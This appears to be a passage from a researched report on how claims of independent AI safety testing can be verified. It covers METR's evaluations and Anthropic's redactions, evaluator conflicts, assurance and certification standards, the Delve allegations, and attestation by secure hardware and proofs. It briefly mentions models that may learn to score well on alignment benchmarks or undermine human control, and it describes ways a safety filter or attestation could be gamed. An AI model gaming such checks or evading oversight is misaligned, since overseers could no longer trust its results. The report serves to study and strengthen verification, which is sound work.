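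The reason for withholding the material is plausible, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing a method for going faster could add to the danger. The reason is also commercially convenient, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material would help a competitor.

Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for withholding evidence from public bodies, which can read it in confidence, than from the public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day that commercial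 sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public but does not prevent a company from giving it to a committee confidentially. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

An earlier disclosure by Anthropic suggests why the underlying evidence matters. Brinsa describes how the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but only someone with the private version could tell how close that estimate was to two.

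Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about the risk of losing control of AI should be public because the science is so young. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. Relying on one team's private judgement is riskier when experts lack an agreed method, even if the team is honest, because other researchers cannot find its mistakes.

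### Who decides what the public reads?

Developers usually control at least part of what evaluators publish, but the terms differ widely:

| Work by METR | Developer's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information | No change to conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
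| Study of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October 2026 | No veto; redactions only in preset categories | METR may comment on redactions |

A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Anthropic had a veto over the October review and redacted nothing, but it removed most of the best evidence from the November study. Readers need to know both what the developer could have blocked and what it did block, and METR reported both in each case. The November study began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access terms, and Anthropic had broader redaction rights in it than those terms allow.

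Contracts can also restrict who may talk about early snapshots. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. In one, confidential information includes the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. In another, it includes the outputs of any model or snapshot that is not yet public. A team that tested an early snapshot could therefore need permission to publish its results even after a later version went on sale. A third excerpt exempts non-commercial research on OpenAI's publicly released version. These terms restrict testers most when they discuss snapshots that the public cannot examine.

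Some of this control has a good purpose. Evaluators may see security details or commercial secrets, and a company is more likely to share them if it can check a draft for accidental disclosure. It can also correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a structured way to do that, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. They suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

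### Money, friendships and job offers

A developer that pays its evaluator gains some influence over it, even if the payment doesn't depend on the findings, because an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

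METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November study and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Other ties are harder to remove. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR staff might have to withdraw if accountants' independence rules applied to them. During the November study, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict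 reviewed that person's work.

Evaluators can also become dependent on the companies that give them access. METR acknowledged in the November study that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. A company can thus limit an evaluation by narrowing what the evaluators examine, even if it changes nothing in the report.

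METR's published findings are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. On the day it released the November study, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed there that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, an evaluator that is willing to disagree in public may not have seen everything it needed.

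### Too few evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A single evaluator, METR, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside four of those companies, each of which provided access to its most capable internal models. When the same small group checks most of the industry, a mistake in its methods can affect the assessments of several developers, and few others have the access needed to notice it. METR also has limited staff, so it has to choose which claims to examine.

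Government institutes could add capacity without taking companies' money, but in the UK they too have depended on companies' cooperation. Ruberry reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, Kelly wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute would reportedly not get access to either company's new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

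The UK government gave a more positive account in December. In *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a written parliamentary question and answer, the MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause its next model. Chris Elmore replied on 3 December that the institute works closely with Anthropic and other developers, and that it still tests the most capable models before release. The answer doesn't name the models, so the institute could still have missed some. If a product page mentions testing by the institute, a customer has to check which model it tested, because the institute may not have received the newest one.

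## What do assurance standards require of the tester and the report?

Accountants regularly examine companies' statements for readers who cannot check them. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, covers statements that are not about past financial results and could apply to a claim of safety testing. The person who works under it, called the practitioner, writes an assurance report, which gives a conclusion on whether a company's statement meets stated criteria. ISAE 3000 fixes many of the terms in advance, whereas METR negotiates its terms with each developer.

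Practitioners who are not accountants, such as AI evaluators, can use the standard if they follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. Their reports must identify the rules they followed.

### Making the clinic's claim checkable

Suppose the clinic asks the integrator for an assurance report on the sentence "our assistant has been red-teamed by independent experts". The practitioner would begin by establishing each company's role. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by a firm that audits AI systems, counts five parties under ISAE 3000:

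- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination.
- The measurer or evaluator compares that thing with the criteria.
- The engaging party commissions the work.
- The practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion.
- The intended users rely on the report.

The integrator would be the engaging party and the clinic an intended user. But the developer is the responsible party for the March red teaming because it arranged the test. The report must identify the responsible party, and that alone would show the clinic that the integrator had not commissioned the test.

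The practitioner then needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging the statement. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. The website's sentence has none, because it doesn't define "red-teamed" or "independent". The integrator could propose these:

1. The testers attacked the assistant with its own prompt, tools and filters.
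2. No tester worked for, or held shares in, a company that built any part of the assistant.
3. The assistant still runs the snapshot that the testers attacked.

The clinic's assistant fails the first and third criteria. It would pass an easier set that required only that outsiders had once attacked the underlying model. A practitioner should reject criteria that leave out something important to the reader, but a customer still has to read the criteria to know what the conclusion means.

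ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements. If the integrator's statement left out the June snapshot change, and the change mattered to the clinic's decision, the practitioner could not give the statement a clean conclusion.

### Evidence and its limits

The practitioner must plan the work knowing that the statement may be wrong. If two pieces of evidence conflict, such as a test report dated March and access logs that start in April, the practitioner must do more work to resolve the conflict. The company must also confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows about. This confirmation resembles the assurance checklist that OpenAI completed for METR, but ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to compare the confirmation with the other evidence and to reconsider the company's integrity if the confirmation seems unreliable.

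Most accountants couldn't judge whether an attack on a chatbot was competent, so they would need an expert. The practitioner must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work and decide whether the result is adequate. Naming the expert in the report doesn't reduce the practitioner's responsibility for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the provisions on outside experts to fit new ethics rules, and the changes take effect on 15 December 2026.

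Sometimes a practitioner cannot get the evidence. For example, the developer might refuse to show the testers' notes to one hired by the integrator. The practitioner would then have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

The report must include a statement on independence, a summary of the work and a date. Most of the AI evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues reviewed did not mention conflicts of interest, so even these basic requirements would improve on common practice. The practitioner must also keep a file detailed enough for an experienced outsider to understand what the team did and found, which would help anyone who later investigated the claim.

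The standard does less to establish whether the result still holds. The practitioner has no duty to do further work after signing the report. If the host changed the snapshot a week later, the report would still be valid for the earlier snapshot, and nobody would have to tell the clinic.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and may rely more on interviews, examine fewer records and test the company's controls less. For the March exercise, reasonable assurance might involve contacting the testers directly and tracing a sample of reported attacks to the original logs. Limited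 assurance might involve interviewing the developer's staff and checking that the published summary matched their answers.

A limited assurance report must state that it provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance report. Readers can also recognise it by its negatively worded conclusion.

Agreed-upon procedures are a separate service that provides no assurance. The practitioner performs checks agreed with the engaging party and reports the findings. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* applies to work agreed since 1 January 2022. IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018) states that the practitioner does not gather evidence to express an opinion of any kind.

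| Type of work | What the practitioner might write about the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the statement about red teaming is accurate in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared the snapshot identifier in the test report with the one in the host's settings on 1 September. They differed." |

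The last entry would be the most useful to the clinic's manager, though it may look the weakest. It answers one of the four questions exactly, and a practitioner could probably do the work in a day. The IAASB says that regulators, funding bodies and creditors all ask for such reports. But the practitioner performs only the checks on the list. If the integrator chose those checks and left out the comparison of snapshots, an accurate report could still miss the mismatch.

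Even in a reasonable assurance report, the practitioner would give an opinion on the integrator's statement, so a statement accurately reporting that the testers had found serious flaws would also receive a clean conclusion.

### How SOC 2 reports treat suppliers

Software companies more often give their customers a SOC 2 report, which follows rules set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. An accountant examines the company's description of its system and tests its controls, the routine measures it uses to keep its commitments to customers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

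In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant uses the AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None of these categories is about harmful answers from a chatbot. Red teaming of a model would normally appear in the report only if the company had listed it among its controls.

Most software companies depend on suppliers for part of their service. The AICPA calls a supplier a subservice organisation if the company can keep its commitments only when the supplier's controls work too. SOC 2 has two ways of handling such a supplier.

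Under the carve-out method, the company describes the supplier's service but leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. It lists the types of control that it assumes the supplier has, which the AICPA calls complementary subservice organisation controls. The accountant does not test these controls but does test how the company monitors the supplier, for example whether the company's staff read the supplier's SOC 2 report each year and follow up on any problems in it.

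Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls as well as the company's own, and the accountant tests both. The supplier has to cooperate with the accountant and provide its own written assertion about its part of the system.

Suppose the integrator promises its customers that outside experts red-team every snapshot before the assistant uses it. The developer arranges the red teaming, so the developer is the subservice organisation. A clean Type 2 report would support a different sentence under each method:

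| Method | What the accountant tested | Sentence the integrator could support |
|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | The integrator's own checks on the developer | "Before adopting a snapshot, we check that its developer has published a red-teaming report. We assume that the testing took place as described." |
| Inclusive | Those checks and the developer's red-teaming process | "From January to June, our model's developer had outside experts red-team each snapshot before we adopted it." |

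Neither report would support the claim "our assistant has been red-teamed", because in both cases the testers attacked only the model. To support that claim, the integrator would have to have the assistant itself red-teamed, list the red teaming as a control and let the accountant examine the records.

The inclusive method gives the clinic better evidence, but it is hard to arrange with a large supplier. A developer with thousands of business customers has little reason to open its records to each customer's accountant. It is easier for the developer to commission one SOC 2 report on itself and give that report to all its customers, while each customer uses the carve-out method.

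This arrangement works only if the developer's report covers the control that the integrator assumed. A developer's SOC 2 report might cover passwords, backups and access to customer data but not red teaming. There may also be more than one carve-out. If the integrator's report carves out the host and the host's report carves out the developer, the clinic could hold genuine reports from two careful accountants who had not examined any red teaming.

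### What the ISO standards certify

Many AI companies cite ISO and IEC standards on their websites, and each standard applies to a different kind of organisation. A certification body audits a company and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do so.

| Standard | Who uses it | What conformity shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | The company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, responsibilities and reviews |
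| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies against 42001 | The body is competent to audit such management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify or validate claims | The body is competent and impartial in confirming claims |

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown an auditor how it assigns responsibility for AI risks and responds to problems. The certificate does not include any product's test results. A chatbot could do badly in red teaming and its maker could still keep the certificate, provided the company dealt with the failure through its management system.

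According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It applies to an integrator's auditor rather than to the integrator or its chatbot, so displaying "42006" is not evidence that the chatbot is safe.

ISO/IEC 17025 is much closer to testing. A laboratory following it must identify the item it tested, give the date, and state in its report that the results relate only to that item. These rules would have tied the findings of the March red teaming to one snapshot. However, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) stress in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that applying a test correctly does not show that the test can support the conclusion drawn from it.

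ISO/IEC 17029 fits the clinic's problem best because it concerns claims. It distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. The claim "Experts red-teamed this snapshot in March" needs verification, while "The assistant will be safe for patients" needs validation and far more evidence. The standard sets rules for the body doing the checking, but somebody still has to write a detailed scheme for claims about AI testing.

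### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is one of several assurance schemes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls on subjects from security to effects on society. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent every quarter, and a separate firm audits the applicant's documents and operations every year.

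An AIUC-1 certificate, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, means that someone has tested the product itself by attacking it. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts and that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The tests are repeated every quarter, so their results are less likely to be out of date than those of a single test before launch.

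The scheme deals with inherited claims through checks on suppliers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to have a process for examining the companies behind the underlying model, including their data handling and security. This process could prompt an integrator to ask the developer for the March report, but it would not by itself establish that the March testers had done their work well.

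AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to look for those details and the model versions, since a certificate that refers only to "the agent" probably won't cover the agent they use.

There are also conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the rules, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance to the companies that pass. The company selling the agent chooses and pays its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost them money in claims on unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells and which harms the policies cover. For example, an agent that insulted patients might never lead to a claim.

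Established audit firms have begun to take part in AIUC-1. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI, the British standards and certification company, offers the audit of operations. Their participation makes AIUC-1 easier to obtain, but AIUC still decides who may audit compliance with the rules it wrote.

### AEF-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

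AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions under which an evaluator can call its work independent. The Forum, an association of outside evaluators, updated the standard in December 2025. The conditions cover access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, and openness about methods and results. AEF-1 does not certify products. According to Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators must recuse themselves if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company being evaluated.

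SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the released product, with the same tools and safeguards, and for versions without safety filters. Its public reports state which configurations it tested, when it had access and who paid. Developers may identify confidential business information for removal but may not remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

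A reader of such a report could answer three of the four questions: whether the test took place, who did it and on which system. SecureBio corrects its reports if it finds errors or changes its opinion, which helps with the fourth, although it cannot know about every later change to a product. The evidence that it applies these practices to every assessment is its own statement. Neither AEF-1 nor SecureBio's additional rules amount to an inspection by an outside body.

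AEF-1 also barely covers products built on another company's model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, addresses that gap with its AI Controls Matrix, which divides security and governance controls among the companies in the supply chain. The matrix distinguishes model providers from application providers and includes guidance for the customer's auditors.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors check whether the developer's assurance policies cover automated updates and retraining. The Alliance also has auditors check whether the customer assessed the risks of its model and application providers, and ask how the customer maintains assurance when a provider changes the model. The developer would therefore have to explain what it retested before June, and the clinic would have to explain what it did when the snapshot changed.

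Dividing the controls among companies makes it harder for each company to assume that another has done the work, but someone still has to check that the assigned controls together cover the product.

### The allegations against Delve

All these schemes depend on auditors actually doing the work. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that automates security compliance, of supplying customers with false evidence. The allegations concern security and privacy rather than AI safety tests, but they involve SOC 2, which many AI companies use.

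DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve gave customers evidence of tests, board meetings and procedures that had never happened. It also alleged that Delve in effect did the auditor's job by producing the same report for every customer, and that audit firms approved these reports without proper independent work. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers who compared notes and used a leaked internal spreadsheet. The group reported that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. According to Development Corporate, the repeated passages included the same grammatical errors.

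Delve denies the allegations. It said that it does not generate audit reports, and 1 Smart Business Story reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, calling the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated".

The accusers are anonymous, and their published investigation is not a finding by a court or regulator. Accounts also differ on basic facts. 1 Smart Business Story named the AI company Lovable among the clients leaving Delve, while Infinity Compliance reported Lovable's statement that it was not a customer.

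The similarity between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors reuse standard text and a shared template would repeat its mistakes in every report. But a template could not explain a record of a board meeting that never took place. To settle that allegation, an investigator would need to compare the evidence in individual reports with the customers' calendars, minutes and logs.

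If the allegations are true, many of Delve's customers may have unknowingly made false claims. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications could themselves face liability. A clinic that received a fabricated report would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, since such a report can contain every section the standard requires.

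### Invented data from testing laboratories

Medical devices have a powerful regulator and a longer history of outside testing than AI products, but the regulator has still received false results. In February 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned device makers that it was receiving more applications with unreliable data from outside laboratories. Some laboratories had invented results or copied them from tests of other devices. The FDA said numerous laboratories in China and India were among the sources.

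The FDA held device makers responsible for the data they submitted, even though a maker could have paid for a test, received a convincing report and submitted it in good faith. It urged manufacturers to examine the laboratories they hired and to verify the results themselves, and said that it had been unable to authorise some devices because of unreliable data.

The FDA could detect copied results partly because it receives applications from many companies and can compare them. A clinic manager with one red-teaming report has nothing to compare it with. An organisation that collected AI test records from many suppliers could look for similar signs of copying, such as identical attack logs for two different products.

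### Accreditation and inspection

The FDA also runs a voluntary accreditation scheme to make laboratories' results more trustworthy. Accreditation bodies that the FDA recognises assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and the FDA's own requirements for particular tests. The FDA can withdraw recognition from a laboratory whose work is inadequate. The manufacturer still pays for the test, but it does not decide whether the laboratory is competent.

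Accreditation bodies answer to national governments or to international agreements under which they assess one another. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, requires the organisations it accredits to follow the current editions of its rules. BSI holds accreditation from UKAS and from bodies in the US and the Netherlands to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation covers audits of management systems, not red teaming.

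Kalkar and colleagues found that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators yet exist. Laws that require an evaluation often let companies do it themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering both. The most explicit system of outside certification was in Dubai's international financial centre, where the data protection commissioner accredits the certification bodies.

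Governments have begun to set rules for AI evaluators. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for official recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require any company to have its AI evaluated, but Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028.

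An evaluator may do poor work after it has been recognized. Kalkar and colleagues propose inspecting AI evaluators, much as the PCAOB inspects audits of public companies' accounts in the US. An oversight body would examine a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It could order unsupported work to be redone at the evaluator's expense, and withdraw recognition after serious or repeated failures. Evaluators might also receive test cases with known answers, mixed in with their ordinary work to keep them from preparing.

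The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms that issue them are subject to state licensing and peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their work. If the allegations about Delve are true, those safeguards did not stop hundreds of reports from reaching customers.

Inspection also doesn't solve the problem of who pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The researchers want AI companies to pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrators would choose and pay the evaluator. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit if demand for such work grows. But their plan would also stop evaluators from winning business by promising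 an easy test.

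## Can signatures, secure hardware or mathematical proofs show that a test took place?

Readers of an assurance report still have to trust the person who signed it. Some researchers want to replace part of that trust with records that a computer can check. A digital signature can identify who made a statement about a test, and secure hardware can report which test software ran on which model. A mathematical proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, even if the model's weights stay secret.

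### Signed files and signed test records

To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's owner signed that exact file. A large model consists of many files, so the signer computes a hash of each one (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a tool that does this for AI models.

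The same method works for test records. In-toto, an open framework for documenting how software is made, has a format for signed statements that contain a file's hash and a claim about the file, such as a test result. If the experts who attacked the clinic's model in March had signed a record like this, a reader could have seen who vouched for the findings and which snapshot they were about. The integrator could still have quoted the findings, but it could not have produced the experts' signature on a test of its own assistant.

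A developer can sign a record of a test that never happened, and the signature will still be valid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts from AI providers because the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A signature from the testers is better evidence, since they risk their own reputations, but it still depends on their honesty. Signers can also put any date on a record. Posting the record to a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove entries without being detected, at least shows that it existed by the date it was posted.

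Even these simple records are rare. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems after release, found that Amazon, Google and OpenAI did not sign the results from the evaluation tools they offered customers. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' reasoning, but they do so to recognise it when a customer sends it back in a later request.

A signed record also would not let the clinic check whether the model answering its patients is the one the experts tested. The clinic could read the hash of the tested snapshot, but it could not compute the hash of the model in use, because the host holds that model's files.

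### Running the test inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can report which code it is running. The operator of the server is not supposed to be able to read or alter anything inside it. The signed report is called remote attestation, and it is the computing form of attestation that RFC 9334 describes. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists what an outsider checks in it:

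- The signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer.
- The hash of the loaded code and settings matches the hash of an approved version.
- The report contains a fresh number that the outsider supplied, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this technology to safety benchmarks. They wanted a method for parties that don't trust each other. A developer does not want to hand over its weights, and an auditor does not want to hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The audit works as follows:

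1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The secure area starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The developer and the auditor check its attestation before they send anything.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and questions. Only the secure area can decrypt them.
4. The secure area runs the test and produces a single overall result.
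5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log.
6. When the host later serves customers, it loads the model into a secure area of the same kind. The software there compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

With each answer, the customer receives an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the test result. In the clinic's case, the new snapshot in June would have had a different hash, so the host could not have kept serving it under the March result. Any change to the weights alters the hash, including small changes that the statistical tests of API outputs described earlier can miss.

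The method covers only what is inside the secure area. Schnabl and colleagues tested a model alone, as the March experts did. For the evidence to cover the clinic's assistant, the integrator would also have to put the assistant's system prompt and calendar software inside, and someone would have to test the combination.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and used it to run Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

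| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, inside the enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same kind of processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the chip that normally runs such models.

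The paper's summary gives the overhead as 2.2 times compared with ordinary processors and 21.7 times compared with GPUs. The second figure compares the last two rows of the table, so it leaves out the enclave. The enclave's full overhead compared with the GPU is about 48 times.

Even that is affordable for a single test. A benchmark of 500 questions that used 200 tokens each would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours, so time would be a bigger obstacle than money for a long test. Serving customers this way would be too slow, because a chatbot would produce fewer than two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

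### Does a test of a compressed model count?

The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues used a version compressed to four bits per weight. In an optional step of their method, the enclave itself compresses the full model and logs a statement that the compressed version came from it. They suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and present the audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation.

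The logged statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full-precision model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the full-precision model on the GPU scored 58.9%. Their rates of toxic answers on another test were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. But the compressed model's rate ranged from 1.7% to 2.4% across three set-ups, mainly because the model chooses its words partly at random. A test of this size could not have detected a modest loss of safety. The two versions also ran with different context sizes (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression.

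An audit of a compressed model is therefore direct evidence only about that model. A host could avoid the problem by serving the exact compressed version the auditor tested. Otherwise the developer needs separate evidence that the full model is no more likely to fail, ideally from a test of the full model.

### Secure hardware on GPUs

Newer GPUs can run larger models in a protected mode. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version of their system on such GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times, but did not build one. In 2025 they also noted that this mode did not yet work across several GPUs, which rules out the largest models.

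According to Ansari, NVIDIA documents protected computing for its H100 and B200 chips, and Google Cloud sells related services. But none of the four providers in his review (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) let customers of its model API obtain an attestation of which model answered. Ansari rates such attestation as "near-term", meaning two to three years from use, and attributes its absence to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

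Microsoft's Azure has gone further. Bicakci, who did not review Azure separately, describes a service there that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine, under a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

### Proof that a filter ran

An integrator may advertise a safety filter and then skip it to save time, or set it up wrongly. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a user check whether the filter ran. The filter's code has to be public. It runs in a secure area of the hardware, inside a wrapper program that handles every message to and from the agent. The hardware records a hash of this public code before the integrator loads its private agent, so the agent's prompt stays secret. For each answer, the hardware signs the hash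 of the code together with a hash of the message and the answer. The user can recompute both hashes and compare them with the signed ones.

Jin and colleagues attacked their own system by changing a line of the filter's code ten times and altering the attestation and the answer 100 times each. The check caught every change. The secure area made the system 34% slower on average. Creating an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only $0.19 an hour.

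A valid attestation shows that the filter ran, but the answer may still be unsafe. In the experiment, the filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the code is public, a dishonest integrator can also repeatedly test its agent against the filter until the agent gets past it. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety.

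Another gap in their set-up is that Llama Guard 3 and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, both ran outside the secure area, and the program reached them through APIs. The attestation therefore covered the code that sent the text to Llama Guard, but not the model that judged it. If the company hosting Llama Guard had substituted a weaker filter, the attestation would still have been valid.

Within those limits, the method would let the clinic's supplier replace the vague claim "our assistant has safeguards" with "every reply passes through version 3 of this filter", which the clinic could check on any reply it chose. The clinic would still need test results for the filter.

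### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, explains how a provider can use one without disclosing its model:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash. It cannot later change the weights and still match the commitment.
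2. A user sends a request.
3. The provider returns an answer and a proof of the statement "the model behind this commitment, given this request, produces this answer".
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment.

The user learns that the statement is true, but learns nothing about the weights, who trained the model or whether anyone tested it. The commitment can help check safety claims when two sets of proofs refer to it. If the experts had received proofs with the model's answers in March, and the clinic received proofs under the same commitment in September, the clinic would know that both sets of answers came from the same weights.

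Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A proof system saves effort by checking each multiplication without repeating it. Let X be the input, W the weights and Y the result that the provider claims. Wang's system uses the following identity, which holds for every number z if Y is correct:

Σᵢ Σⱼ zⁱᵇ⁺ʲ Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ zⁱᵇ Xᵢₖ) (Σⱼ zʲ Wₖⱼ)

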